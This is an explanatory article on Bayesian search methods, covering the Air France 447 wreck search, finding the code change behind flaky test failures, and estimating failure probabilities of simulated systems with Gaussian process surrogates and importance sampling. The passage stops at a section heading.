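For the surface search, the team used US Coast Guard tables to calculate q, the probability that every flight and ship would miss floating debris from a given location. They doubted that an effective search would have found nothing for almost six days, so they assigned a 70% probability that the whole search had been ineffective for some unknown reason.

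For the acoustic search, the team estimated that a sensor would detect a working beacon at least 90% of the time. They capped this probability at 0.9 for every sensor because estimates based on manufacturers' specifications and operators' opinions tend to be optimistic. They also gave each beacon an 80% chance of surviving the crash. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the probability of detecting at least one was 0.92. If they always survived or failed together, it was 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The team weighted these cases 0.25 and 0.75, which gave a detection probability of 0.77 and a miss probability of 0.23.

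Stone, Keller and colleagues (2019), in *Search Analysis for the Underwater Wreckage of Air France Flight 447*, also calculated the cumulative probability that the underwater searches would succeed. It was 41% after the acoustic search, 45% after the first sonar search and 58% after the second. If neither beacon had worked, it was only 29%. Shortly before the 2011 search, FlightGlobal reported the 58% and 29% figures, along with Metron's warning that a high probability of success would take substantial additional effort.

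### The discovery in April 2011

Metron's report of January 2011 contained two maps, one using the detection probabilities above and one assuming that both beacons had failed. *In Search of Air France Flight 447* (2011), Stone's article for INFORMS, the operations research society, says that data from past crashes made a double failure look very unlikely. The team still had doubts about the beacons, so they drew the second map. The area near the centre of the circle had a high probability on both maps.

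The new search began on 25 March 2011. Underwater vehicles with sonar worked outwards from the centre, skipping only areas that sonar had already covered. On 2 April they found a cluster of echoes about 600 m long and 200 m wide, and photographs taken the next day confirmed that it was the wreck. It lay 3,900 m down, in a high-probability area of the map based on the assumption that the beacons had failed. The acoustic search had passed over the site in June 2009.

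### Two passes over the same dead beacon

The BEA later reconstructed that a ship had towed a listening device past the wreck on 22 and 23 June 2009, at about 2,350 m and 2,000 m, staying within 2,500 m for half an hour each time. An operator could in principle have heard a working beacon on either pass, so hearing nothing counted as evidence against the correct location.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose one cell of a map has a 30% probability of containing a wreck, and a pass over it detects a working beacon 90% of the time. If the beacon is certain to be working, one silent pass lowers the cell's probability to 0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7), or about 4%. If there is instead a 20% chance that the beacon is dead, a pass would miss a wreck in the cell with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, and the cell's probability falls only to about 11%.

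The ship then makes a second pass, which is also silent. It is tempting to multiply 0.28 by itself and conclude that two passes would both miss the wreck with a probability of only 0.078. But a beacon that was dead on the first pass is still dead on the second. The correct probability is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.208, so the second pass adds little evidence. Keeping a joint distribution over the wreck's location and the beacon's condition avoids the mistake:

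| Wreck and beacon (invented example) | Before | After one silent pass | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the cell, beacon working | 24% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| In the cell, beacon dead | 6% | 7.7% | 7.9% |
| Elsewhere, beacon working | 56% | 71.4% | 73.5% |
| Elsewhere, beacon dead | 14% | 17.9% | 18.4% |

The cell's probability never drops below about 8%, however many silent passes follow. Over those passes, the probability that the beacon is dead rises from 20% to 26%. If the ships had covered every possible location equally well, one silent pass would have raised the probability of a dead beacon to 71% and left the location map unchanged.

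Metron's calculation allowed for dead beacons, but it multiplied the miss probability by 0.23 for every pass within range, as if the beacons had a new chance to work each time. Based on the depths in the BEA's reconstruction, the two passes came within roughly 1,600 m and 1,050 m of the wreck horizontally, both inside the 1,730 m range. They would therefore have multiplied the weight of the true location by about 0.05. If each beacon instead either worked on both passes or was dead on both, the factor would be about 0.17 with the same survival and sensor figures, three times as large. The team handled the surface search better in this respect, because it applied its 70% allowance once to the whole six days.

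Stone and colleagues write that a joint distribution would have handled their doubts better than two separate maps. They also conclude that the crash damaged the beacons, because the one the BEA recovered gave no signal when connected to a charged battery. The BEA is more cautious, describing the recovered beacon's signal as abnormal even with a new battery but considering a test made two years later inconclusive about the beacon's state just after the crash. Nobody found the other beacon. The towed listening devices had not recorded the raw sound, so nobody could check afterwards for a faint signal the operators had missed.

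### Deciding where to search next

Metron's task was to produce the map, and the BEA decided how to use it. An older theory, which began with the US Navy's hunt for enemy submarines, deals with that decision. Koopman published much of the mathematics in 1956, and Stone later wrote a textbook on it. The basic problem divides the area into cells. Cell j has a probability p(j) of containing the object, and b_j(z) is the probability that z hours of searching there would find it if it is there. With T hours available, the searcher chooses the hours z_j for each cell to maximise

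P(detection) = Σ p(j) b_j(z_j), subject to Σ z_j ≤ T.

If each extra hour in a cell adds less to the probability of detection than the hour before, a greedy strategy solves this exactly. The searcher always puts the next bit of effort into the cell where it adds most, which is the one with the largest p(j) × b_j′(z_j).

Suppose a rugged cell has a 50% probability of containing the wreck and a flat cell has 30%. Sonar works better over flat ground, so let the detection functions after z hours of searching be 1 − e^(−0.1z) for the rugged cell and 1 − e^(−0.3z) for the flat one. At first, searching raises the probability of finding the wreck by 0.05 per hour in the rugged cell and 0.09 per hour in the flat one. The searcher should therefore start with the flat cell, although the wreck is less likely to be there. After about two hours the rates are equal, and she should then spend three hours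 in the rugged cell for every hour in the flat one.

This rule is based only on the chance of detection, not on what the searcher would learn from a failed search. Barker (1977), in *Information Theory and the Optimal Detection Search*, proved that with exponential detection functions like these, the plan most likely to find the object also leaves the least informative posterior if it fails. The plan searches the most promising places until they are no better than the others, so a failure leaves the probability more evenly spread.

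A searcher who only needs to know which area contains the object can sometimes do better by leaving one area unsearched. *An Optimal Strategy for a Whereabouts Search* shows that this is the best plan when there are n equally likely areas and n searches, each with the same detection probability. Take three areas, three searches and a detection probability of 0.5. Searching each area once finds the object half the time. If the searches fail, the searcher has to guess among three equally likely areas, so overall she identifies the right one 67% of the time. If she searches one area twice, another once and the third not at all, she finds the object only 42% of the time. But by guessing the unsearched area whenever the searches fail, she identifies the right area 75% of the time overall. The BEA needed to recover the flight recorders, so correctly guessing the area would not have been enough.

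A search plan is optimal only according to the searcher's own probabilities. *On the nonexistence of a genuinely optimal solution to the search problem* (2023) defines the optimal plan as the one that maximises the searcher's subjective probability of detection throughout the search. *On the true detection probability* (2023) proves that, under mild conditions, for any prior there is another prior whose optimal plan has a higher true probability of detection at every moment than the plan based on the first. The searcher cannot know which prior that is. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) shows that the true detection probability of a subjectively optimal plan approaches one as the search time grows without limit. This result does not help when the detector cannot work, as when searchers listen for a dead beacon.

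### Did Bayesian analysis find the wreck?

Stone and colleagues argue that failing to use a Bayesian approach in planning the 2010 search delayed the discovery by up to a year. The statistician Welsh (2014), in *Discussion*, agreed that a Bayesian analysis suited the problem but doubted that the method deserved so much of the credit. The earlier searches had also relied on assumptions and evidence, and he suspected that differences in these inputs mattered more than the choice of technique. If the analysts had built into the prior a belief that the acoustic search ruled out the area it covered, they would not have found the wreck. Welsh also noted that a Bayesian analysis accounts only for the uncertainties that analysts choose to include, and he asked, for example, whether the team had allowed for uncertainty in the scenario weights.

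*Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (Stone, 2014) accepted that Bayesian analysis needs careful use, but argued that the search required subjective judgements and that classical statistics has no framework for combining them. Welsh had asked what a Bayesian version of the oceanographers' drift analysis would have shown. Stone replied that Metron's drift scenario was an attempt at one, using the oceanographers' own preferred estimate of the currents, and that it gave very low probability to the region containing the 2010 rectangle.

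The drift comparison gives Stone some support, since Metron's version spread the probability much more widely than the rectangle did. But it does not test the method cleanly, because the oceanographers had combined several estimates of the currents and Metron used only one. The two beacon maps support Welsh, because they used the same method and differed only in the assumption about the beacons. The map's contribution is also hard to isolate, because the BEA says that its own review of the earlier searches, reinforced by Metron's study, led it to search systematically from the centre, and that it had considered the possibility of dead beacons.

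## Finding the code change behind an intermittent test failure

Software teams keep an ordered record of every change to their code. When an automated test that used to pass begins to fail, the cause is usually one of the recent changes, which programmers call the *culprit*. The team rarely has a test result for every change. Running T tests on N configurations after each of M changes takes N × M × T runs, which soon becomes impossible, according to Git's documentation. Hundreds of changes can therefore separate the last version known to work from the first one known to fail.

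### Bisection and the false pass

*Bisection* is binary search over the list of changes. Suppose there are 1,024 candidates, numbered from oldest to newest. The developer tests the code as it stood after change 512. If the test fails, the culprit is change 512 or an older one, and if it passes, the culprit is newer. Ten such tests reduce the 1,024 candidates to one. As far as Henderson, Dorward and colleagues (2023) can tell in *Flake Aware Culprit Finding*, the idea comes from a command that Linus Torvalds added to the version-control system Git in 2005.

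Bisection assumes that every version before the culprit passes the test and every later one fails it. *Time Travel* (2025), which describes bisection assisted by a language model, says that this rarely holds in practice. One reason is that many tests are *intermittent*, or flaky, meaning they can pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code.

Suppose the bug makes the test fail in 10% of runs on any version that contains it, and the test never fails on older versions. One failure proves that a version contains the bug, but a pass is weak evidence because a version with the bug also passes 90% of the time. A developer who runs the test once per version will find the change that introduced the bug in about one search in 400.

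The usual remedy is to repeat the test. On a version with the bug, 29 runs will all pass with probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. Bisection tests ten versions, and on average five of them contain the bug, so the search still identifies the wrong change 21% of the time. The table assumes that the developer stops testing a version as soon as one run fails.

| Method | Chance of finding the culprit | Average number of runs |
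|---|---|---|
| Bisection, one run per version | 0.3% | 10 |
| Bisection, up to 29 runs per version | 79% | 183 |
| Bisection, up to 44 runs per version | 95% | 266 |
| Theoretical limit for any method | 95% | at least 168 |

Bisection cannot recover from a false pass. Suppose the culprit is change 300 but version 512 passes all 29 runs. The developer discards changes 1 to 512, and every version she tests from then on contains the bug. If all nine fail, she blames change 513. But applying Bayes' rule to the same results gives odds of about 24 to 1 that the culprit is among the discarded changes. Any of those 512 changes could be the culprit if there was a false pass at the first step, which had a 4.7% chance, and 512 × 0.047 is about 24. openSUSE's *git stochastic bisection*, a project proposal, also notes that one false result is enough to send the search into an unrelated part of the history.

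Repeating the test becomes very slow when failures are rarer. The blog post *bayesian bisection* (2024) describes a test that failed about once in 2,700 runs, each taking around six seconds, with about 1,000 changes to search. A search that accepted a version as good after 2,700 passes in a row would have taken about two days. But a bad version passes that many runs 37% of the time, so the search would have found the right change only about 13% of the time. Requiring twice as many passes would have taken about four days and still missed the right change about half the time.

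### Keeping a probability for every change

*Noisy binary search* keeps a posterior probability for every candidate instead of discarding candidates. In the example, each change starts with a probability of 1/1,024. After a pass on version j, the developer multiplies the probabilities of changes 1 to j by 0.9, the chance that a version with the bug would pass. After a failure, she sets the probabilities of all changes newer than j to zero. She then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1 and uses them to choose the next version to test. She stops when one change's probability reaches a set threshold, such as 95%.

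After 29 passes on version 512, there is still a 4.5% probability that the older half contains the change that causes the failure. Bisection would treat this probability as zero. If later tests keep failing on versions newer than 512, they rule out more and more of the newer half, so the probability of the older half rises and the search goes back to it.

The search in *bayesian bisection* always tests near the posterior median, the point with half the probability on each side. Each passing run moves the median slightly towards newer versions, and a failing run moves it back sharply. Near the end, the search alternates between the version with the suspected change and the one just before it, running the test ten times on each before switching because every switch requires rebuilding the software. If the test sometimes fails on one version but passes every run on the version before it, the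 results are persuasive even to a colleague who distrusts the probabilities.

### The limit on what one run can reveal

Let q be the posterior probability that the tested version contains the bug, which is the total probability of that change and all older ones. The run fails with probability 0.1q, so its expected information gain is

EIG = H(0.1q) − q × H(0.1),

where H(x) is the entropy of an event with probability x. The largest possible value is 0.055 bits, at q = 0.37. Identifying one change among 1,024 takes 10 bits, so any method needs at least about 182 runs on average to approach certainty. If the developer accepts a 5% chance of error, the minimum falls to about 168.

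The best version to test has q of about 0.37, rather than the median's 0.5, because almost all the information comes from failures. A failure has probability 0.1q and narrows the search to changes that held a fraction q of the probability, which gives log₂(1/q) bits. Testing a newer version raises q, which makes a failure more likely but less informative. The expected information from failures is proportional to q × log₂(1/q), which is largest at about 0.37, and including the information from passes barely changes the best q.

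For the first run, this means testing version 382. A failure would rule out 642 candidates and provide 1.42 bits of information, but its probability is only 3.7%. A pass would lower the probability that the bug is already present from 37.3% to 34.9% and reduce the entropy by less than 0.002 bits.

The median yields 0.052 bits per run, about 5% less than the best choice. *bayesian bisection* recommends it as the most informative test, which is true when false passes and false failures are equally likely but not when only passes can be misleading. The loss is small enough that using the median may be worth it for a simpler program. By the same formula, a reliable search for the bug that appeared once in 2,700 runs needs at least about 51,000 runs, or three and a half days, whichever versions are tested.

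### From noisy telephone lines to current bounds

The mathematics of this search began in the study of communication. *Searching with Measurement Dependent Noise* (2016) traces noisy search to Alfréd Rényi's version of twenty questions, in which some answers are wrong. Horstein (1963) studied how to send a number over a line that garbles some of the bits when the sender can see what the receiver got. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) describes his scheme, in which the sender always transmits whether the number is above or below the median of the receiver's posterior. A developer who tests the median version is in the same position as the receiver, and the test corresponds to the noisy line.

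Burnashev and Zigangirov (1974) divided the range into equal intervals and proved how many questions such a search needs. If each answer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the average number needed to find one of n items with an error probability of at most δ is no more than

(log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − p)/p)) / C, where C = 1 − H(p).

C is the *capacity*, the most information one answer can provide on average. For 1,024 changes, a test that is wrong 10% of the time in either direction, and a permitted error of 5%, the formula gives about 33 runs. The intermittent bug needs at least 168 runs because 90% of the runs on affected versions give the wrong result. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) reports that the 1974 bound is essentially tight when the permitted error shrinks slowly as the list grows, and it improves the lower bound for much smaller permitted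 errors.

Karp and Kleinberg (2007) allowed the failure rate to vary between versions, as long as it never falls from one to the next. The number of runs their two methods need grows at the right rate as the list gets longer, but the constants are very large. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, estimate that the better one beats simple repetition only for lists longer than 10 to the power of 100 billion. Their own method uses most of its runs for an ordinary Bayesian search, then a few more to check the places where that search concentrated its runs. On a list of a billion items, simple repetition needed 2.3 times as many runs as their method. They also proved that when the two kinds of error are unequal, no method can beat the capacity limit, and the most informative test is not at the median.

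### Searching when the candidates have no order

Some faults can't be traced to a point in a sequence. A failure might depend on which of several settings is wrong, and each test may divide the possibilities differently. In *generalised binary search*, the searcher chooses the test that divides the remaining hypotheses most evenly. Nowak developed versions for noisy test results, which adjust the weight of each hypothesis and never eliminate one.

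Naghshvar, Javidi and Chaudhuri (2013), in *Noisy Bayesian Active Learning*, proposed choosing tests by a different measure, the *extrinsic Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

EJS(test) = Σ P(h) × D(signals if h is true ‖ signals if another hypothesis is true).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence in bits that a signal gives for the first distribution over the second when the first is correct. The second distribution is an average over every hypothesis except h, weighted by posterior probability. If the average also included h, the formula would be expected information gain.

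Leaving h out matters most near the end of a search. Suppose one hypothesis has reached 99% probability, and a test with 10% errors in both directions can separate it from all the others. The expected information gain is only 0.025 bits, because little uncertainty remains. The EJS value is about 2.5, which reflects how quickly repeated tests would confirm or refute the leading hypothesis. Naghshvar and colleagues divide the search into two phases. Finding the likely hypothesis among M takes roughly log₂(M)/C tests, and becoming confident in it then takes roughly log₂(1/δ)/C₁, where C₁ is the largest divergence that any test can provide. These estimates hold when the available tests can split the hypotheses in every possible way.

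In simulations with a 20% error rate and up to ten hypotheses, the EJS rule needed fewer tests than one of Nowak's methods. The gap between their theoretical guarantees is larger, but Naghshvar and colleagues caution that this may be because the older methods were analyzed loosely. Their own guarantee requires known, independent noise and assumes that every test result is possible under every hypothesis, so it doesn't cover a test that never fails before the bug is introduced.

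### Flake-aware culprit finding at Google

Google lacks the capacity to run every test on every change, so it runs tests only on selected versions. When a test fails, an automatic system searches the changes made since that test last passed. Johnston and Nickell (2021) outlined a Bayesian replacement for bisection at Google in *Flake-Aware Culprit Finding*, and Henderson and colleagues later evaluated it on a large scale.

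They assume the opposite kind of noise from the 1,024-change example: a real bug makes the test fail every time, but a healthy version can also fail, for instance when another program uses up the machine's resources. A pass therefore shows that the tested version doesn't contain the bug, so the system sets the probability of the tested change and all older ones to zero. A failure is only weak evidence of the bug, so the system multiplies the probability of every newer change by the estimated *flake rate*, the chance that a healthy version fails anyway.

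The system also considers the possibility that no code change caused the original failure and it was a fluke. It sets the prior probability of a fluke from the test's history, and gives more of the remaining probability to changes in files that are close to the test in the dependency graph. For a test with a flaky history, it therefore tends to rerun the newest version first, which can end the search quickly. Otherwise it picks the first version at which the cumulative probability reaches one half, or the version just before it if that earlier version is still untested.

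Henderson and colleagues compared their method with bisection on 13,600 test breakages, about 40% of which had no culprit. Every variant of their method was more accurate than every variant of bisection, including one that ran each test eight times. When there was a culprit, the full method found it about 97.5% of the time, compared with 96.1% for bisection with one run per version, and the gap was much wider when there was no culprit. The full method also used fewer runs on average than bisection with two runs per version.

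These results may make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the verified answers came from Google's production system, which already used it. Still, the team verified the answers strictly, rerunning the test at least eight times each on the blamed version and the one before it. They rejected an answer if the test ever passed on the blamed version or always failed on the earlier one.

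The priors saved runs but did not improve accuracy on their own. Choosing versions by an approximate measure of information gain, instead of dividing the probability evenly, had no measurable benefit. That fits the small difference between the median and the optimum in the 1,024-change example. Very flaky tests could still require hundreds of runs. Henderson and colleagues suggest that an organisation could limit the number of runs by not searching for culprits when a test is, say, more than 50% flaky.

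### Better priors and newer tools

In a large project, the change that caused a bug (the culprit) is usually recent. For *BISCEPTER*, Gao, Wüst and colleagues (2026) collected 8,172 bug reports from the GCC compiler, the Linux kernel and the MariaDB database, and found that half the culprits were in the newest 0.69% of the history at the time of the report. Their tool therefore splits the probability in half at each step, instead of the number of changes, using the positions of past culprits as its prior. On the newest reports, held back for testing, it needed 25.75% fewer steps on average than ordinary bisection and did better in 91% of cases.

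BISCEPTER assumes a reliable test, but its prior would be more valuable with an intermittent one. In a history as long as GCC's, with 221,779 changes, knowing only that half the probability lies in the newest 0.69% of changes reduces the entropy from 17.8 bits to 15.2. With a test that fails in 10% of runs, each bit takes about 18 runs, so the prior would save about 47 runs. It would first need adjusting, because Gao and colleagues give zero probability to any position where no past culprit has appeared, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero.

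The search can also start from the failure. *Identifying Bug Inducing Commits by Combining Fault Localisation and Code Change Histories* (2025) ranks changes by how much they affected the code suspected of causing the failure, and uses the scores for weighted bisection. In an industrial project with more than 10 million lines of code, the change responsible ranked among the top five for 87% of the failures studied, and the method reduced inspection effort by 32% on average. *LLMBisect* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses language models for the same task, partly because automated tests are often flaky or unavailable for old versions.

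The tool in *Git Bayesect* (2026) allows for tests that fail without the bug and tests that pass despite it. The user can specify one failure rate before the culprit and another after it, and the tool tests the version with the largest expected information gain. *Git Bayesect* gives an example in which planning two tests ahead beats this greedy strategy. The example has three changes, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25% of being the culprit, and a test that never fails before the bug and fails 90% of the time after it. Testing the oldest version first yields an expected 0.65 bits of information, against 0.56 for the middle one. But starting with the middle version allows a better second test, which raises the expected total after two tests from 1.15 bits to 1.25. Planning ahead matters less when there are many changes, because the searcher can usually find a version close to the ideal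 split.

### If the failure rate is wrong or changes

All these searches depend on an assumed failure rate. Suppose the developer assumes 10% but the bug causes only 2% of runs to fail. After 29 passes on the median version, she calculates a 4.5% probability that it contains the bug, but the correct probability is 36%. *bayesian bisection* argues that a wrong rate only changes the speed of the search, which is reasonable if she keeps testing indefinitely. But she stops at a set confidence, and overestimating the rate makes her reach it too soon. Underestimating it mostly adds extra runs.

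The post estimates the failure rate by dividing failures by total runs on versions known to be bad. It first tests the newest version until it gets one failure. The estimate from these runs is usually too high, averaging about 26% when the true rate is 10%, because an early failure produces a very high estimate. Later runs correct it. *Git Bayesect* doesn't rely on a single estimate. It gives each of the two rates a Beta distribution as a prior, which acts like a count of imaginary failures and passes. For each change that could be the culprit, the tool adds the real results on each side of the change to the imaginary ones, then averages over all the rates consistent with them.

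Neither approach allows for a flakiness rate that changes over the code history. Henderson and colleagues warn that one code change can completely alter how flaky a test is, and their system re-estimates the rate during each search. Treating every test as at least about 10% flaky also improved accuracy, presumably because it kept the system from giving a few failures too much weight.

### If the failures have several causes

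The example assumed that the test never fails before the culprit. Suppose healthy versions fail in 1% of runs for an unrelated reason. A search of 182 runs at the 37% point would include about 115 runs on healthy versions, and the chance that at least one of them fails is about two in three. A single such failure would lead the developer to set the true culprit's probability to zero, and no later result could restore it. She can avoid this mistake if she knows about the 1% and includes it in her model, but the minimum then rises from 182 runs to about 302. Counting only failures with the same error message would take fewer runs, if the message reliably identifies the bug.

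Repeated runs may also share a hidden condition that affects the result. If one machine never triggers the bug, 29 passes on it are little better evidence than one. Failures can also depend on the time of day or an outside service. To detect such conditions, Google's verification checks that the older version can still pass after the newer one has failed, and that the newer one can still fail after the older one has passed. It then repeats the check 17 hours later.

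A range of changes may contain more than one culprit. If one change introduces a failure in 1% of runs and a later one raises the rate to 10%, a search for a single change may identify the later one with high confidence before the older bug has produced a failure. The test would then still fail intermittently after the later change was fixed. Henderson and colleagues say that industrial systems should ideally detect several culprits automatically. *Git Bayesect* lists a single point of change among its assumptions.

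Even a correct answer identifies only the change after which the test began to fail. That change may have altered the program's timing and exposed a defect that had been in the code for years. In that case, reverting the change would stop the failures without removing the defect.

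## Finding the conditions under which a simulated system fails

A simulator lets engineers test an aircraft system, a vehicle or a circuit under conditions that would be dangerous or expensive to create. For each run they choose a *setting*, which is a value for every parameter, such as wind speed, distance or the stiffness of a material. The faults are the settings at which the system fails, and they usually fill a tiny part of the space of possible settings. Because parameters like speed vary continuously, engineers can't list every setting the way a developer looking for a faulty code change can list every candidate. Runs can also be slow. One simulator of impacts on a NASA spacesuit takes 18 hours per run on ten processor cores.

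The search is feasible because similar settings usually give similar results. A run at one setting is therefore evidence about the settings around it.

### Predicting runs that nobody has made

A *surrogate model* is a fast-running statistical model that engineers fit to the completed runs and use to predict the results of runs they haven't done. The usual choice is a *Gaussian process*, which treats the results at any group of settings as random quantities with a joint normal (bell-shaped) distribution. A function called the *kernel* determines how strongly the results at two settings are correlated. The correlation typically weakens as the settings get further apart.

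Take an invented simulator of a drone landing on a pad in gusty wind. The only parameter is the gust frequency, from 0 to 10 hertz. The result is the margin in metres between the drone and the edge of the pad, and a negative margin is a failure. Before any runs, the engineer expects a margin of 3 m at every frequency, with a standard deviation of 1.5 m. She assumes that the margins at two frequencies d hertz apart have a correlation of

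ρ = e^(−d²/2).

She then makes two runs. At 1 hertz the margin is 3 m, as expected. At 4 hertz it is −1 m, which is 4 m worse than expected. The run at 1 hertz is too far away to matter much around 4 hertz, so there the surrogate predicts

mean = 3 − 4ρ, standard deviation = 1.5 × √(1 − ρ²).

At 4 hertz, ρ is 1 and the prediction equals the observed result, with no uncertainty. At 4.8 hertz, ρ is 0.73, so the predicted margin is 0.10 m with a standard deviation of 1.03 m. At 9 hertz, ρ is practically zero and the prediction is the same as before any runs. When several runs matter at once, the general formulas are

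mean(x) = m + kᵀK⁻¹(y − m), variance(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀK⁻¹k.

Here m is the prior mean, y holds the results so far, K holds the covariances between the settings already run, and k holds the covariances between x and each of those settings.

These error estimates depend on the kernel. If the drone has a resonance only a tenth of a hertz wide, a kernel designed for smooth changes over a whole hertz will make the estimates far too small near the resonance.

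### Three rules for choosing the next run

An *acquisition rule* scores every possible setting, and the engineer runs the setting with the best score. The table shows which setting she would run next under each of three such rules.

| Rule | Next frequency | Predicted margin | Standard deviation | Probability of failure | Pass/fail entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most severe failure | 4.4 Hz | −0.69 m | 0.58 m | 89% | 0.51 bits |
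| Failure boundary | 4.8 Hz | 0.10 m | 1.03 m | 46% | 1.00 bits |
| Unexplored space | 9 Hz | 3.00 m | 1.50 m | 2.3% | 0.16 bits |

The severity rule picks the setting where the predicted margin minus one standard deviation is lowest. It comes from *Bayesian optimisation*, a family of methods for finding the highest or lowest value of a function that takes a lot of time or computation to evaluate. The boundary rule picks a setting where the surrogate's prediction of whether the drone would fail has the highest entropy, meaning it is most uncertain. If the simulator always gives the same result for the same setting, this entropy is also the expected information gain about whether that setting fails. The exploration rule picks a setting where the predicted margin has the largest standard deviation.

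Suppose the drone also fails between 8.5 and 9.5 hertz, where it misses the pad by 0.2 m. The severity rule will never find this failure, because the score at 9 hertz is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 m, while some score around 4 hertz is always −1 m or lower, however many runs the engineer makes there. This is correct behavior for a rule meant to find the worst case, but an engineer who fixes only that case will leave the other failure in the design.

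In *Rare Event Detection by Acquisition-Guided Sampling*, Liao, Qian and colleagues (2024) proposed drawing settings at random, with probabilities that rise with their acquisition scores, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. On a test function with three failure regions, ordinary Bayesian optimisation tended to find one region and stay there, while the sampling method found others too. Sampling still missed some regions when they were small. With the strictest failure threshold, one version of it found an average of 1.87 of the three regions in 80 evaluations. They also tried the method on an amplifier circuit with 14 design parameters, where the rare events were unusually good designs rather than failures. Sampling found more of these designs, but a modified optimisation rule found its first ones sooner.

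The boundary rule suits an engineer who wants the failure probability. The tutorial *Gaussian Process Regression for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) explains that estimating this probability means sorting settings into safe and failing ones, so the surrogate needs to be accurate near the boundary but can be crude elsewhere. In *Gaussian process surrogates for failure detection*, Wang, Lin and Li (2015) put a prior on the boundary's location and chose runs by how much information they were expected to give about it. On a two-parameter test function, with four initial runs and nine added ones, their failure estimates had smaller errors than those from an established rule that minimises the variance of the failure probability.

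The boundary rule can also get stuck. The pass/fail entropy is 1 bit wherever the predicted margin is exactly zero, even if the standard deviation is only one millimetre, so a search that maximises entropy exactly can keep returning to a boundary it has already located well. Cole, Gramacy and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based adaptive design for contour finding and estimating reliability*, avoid this by maximising entropy only approximately. They scatter about ten random candidates per parameter, take the one with the highest entropy, and improve it with a local search. Few candidates land right on a well-known boundary, so the chosen point often lies in a broad uncertain area elsewhere.

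### Bayesian safety validation of a runway detector

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, combine several rules in each round. Their method, *Bayesian safety validation*, needs only a pass or fail from each run. It fits a Gaussian process to these outcomes on a transformed scale, so that the predictions are probabilities of failure. Every round then adds three runs:

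- One explores, at the setting where the surrogate's uncertainty is largest.
- One refines the boundary, at a setting where the predicted probability of failure is close to 50%.
- One samples a setting from the predicted failure region, in proportion to how often that setting would occur in use.

The exploring and refining runs also favour settings that are common in use, but this preference fades as the search goes on, so the method eventually covers rare settings too. To estimate the failure probability, the method uses the surrogate to predict the outcome at each point of a 500 by 500 grid, then calculates the share of ordinary use that falls on the points where failure is predicted.

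Moss and colleagues tested how much each rule contributed on an artificial problem with two separate square failure regions, one less likely than the other. Every version had 90 runs, and the results are averages over five repetitions.

| Rules used | Share of runs that failed | Relative error in failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4% | 0.04 |
| Boundary only | 41% | 0.94 |
| Sampling predicted failures only | 71% | 0.22 |
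| All three | 30% | 0.04 |

The boundary rule alone gave a failure probability that was off by 94%, because without exploration it tends to concentrate on a single failure region. Exploration alone estimated the probability about as well as all three rules together, but it found only about four failures in 90 runs, while the three rules together found about 27. Adding the other two rules to exploration would therefore help an engineer who wants examples to fix much more than one who only wants the probability.

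The main application was a neural network that finds the runway in camera images while an autonomous cargo aircraft is landing. A flight simulator generated the images from two parameters, the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway. In 999 simulations, Moss and colleagues found 571 failures, in which the network missed the runway, spread over several separate regions of the parameter space. They estimated a failure probability of 0.0058, and the estimate settled after about 400 simulations. Ordinary sampling would have produced about six failures in 999 runs, and an estimate based on six failures has a relative error of around 40%. The network's true failure probability is unknown, so the test could not measure the error of the 0.0058 estimate.

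### Importance sampling

An engineer can also estimate the failure probability from real runs alone. With ordinary sampling, she draws settings as often as they occur in use and counts failures. If the true failure probability is P, the relative error after n runs is

√((1 − P) / (nP)).

For P = 10⁻⁵, a relative error of 10% takes about ten million runs, of which about 100 fail.

Importance sampling reduces this number. The engineer draws settings from a *proposal*, a distribution in which failures are common, and weights each failure accordingly:

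estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(x) over the failures, where w(x) = f(x) / q(x).

Here f(x) is the probability density of setting x in ordinary use, and q(x) is its density under the proposal. Suppose failures make up 10% of samples from the proposal and all have the same weight, which must then be 10⁻⁵ / 0.1 = 0.0001. In 900 runs the engineer expects 90 failures, which gives an estimate of 90 × 0.0001 / 900 = 10⁻⁵. The relative error is √(0.9 / (900 × 0.1)), or 10%, the same as with ten million ordinary runs.

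The estimate is unbiased only if the proposal can reach every setting that fails. Suppose one failure region accounts for 60% of the failure probability and another for 40%. If the proposal never samples the smaller region, the estimate converges to 6 × 10⁻⁶ instead of the true 10⁻⁵, and its calculated error looks as small as before. A proposal that samples the smaller region once in 10,000 runs gives an unbiased estimate but is not much better in practice. A set of 900 runs has a 91% chance of missing that region, which makes the estimate about 40% too low. If a single run does land there, its weight is so large that the estimate is about five times the true value.

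### Estimating when a spacesuit would fail

Cole and colleagues used a surrogate to build the proposal for the spacesuit simulator. The simulator has four parameters: the impact speed and three that control how the material softens with damage. A run counted as a failure if the maximum contact force exceeded 2,800 pounds-force.

They began with 40 runs spread over the space, then chose 160 more by pass/fail entropy, in batches of ten that could run in parallel. They used the surrogate to predict the force at 100,000 settings drawn from the ordinary distribution. To be cautious, they kept every setting at which the upper 95% limit of the prediction exceeded the threshold, and they fitted the proposal to those settings. They then ran the real simulator at 250 settings drawn from the proposal and weighted the failures. Because this last step uses real runs, errors in the surrogate make the estimate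 less precise but do not bias it, provided the proposal covers every failure region. The 450 runs took about 81,000 core-hours.

The resulting confidence interval was narrower than those from ordinary sampling and from a proposal based on 200 evenly spread runs. All three intervals overlapped, so the comparison does not show that the other estimates were wrong. The evidence is stronger for artificial functions with known failure probabilities. On these functions, with 1,000 evaluations in total, the entropy-based estimates centred on the true values. Surrogates trained on evenly spread runs often predicted no failures, which led to an estimate of zero.

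### When the surrogate misses a failure region

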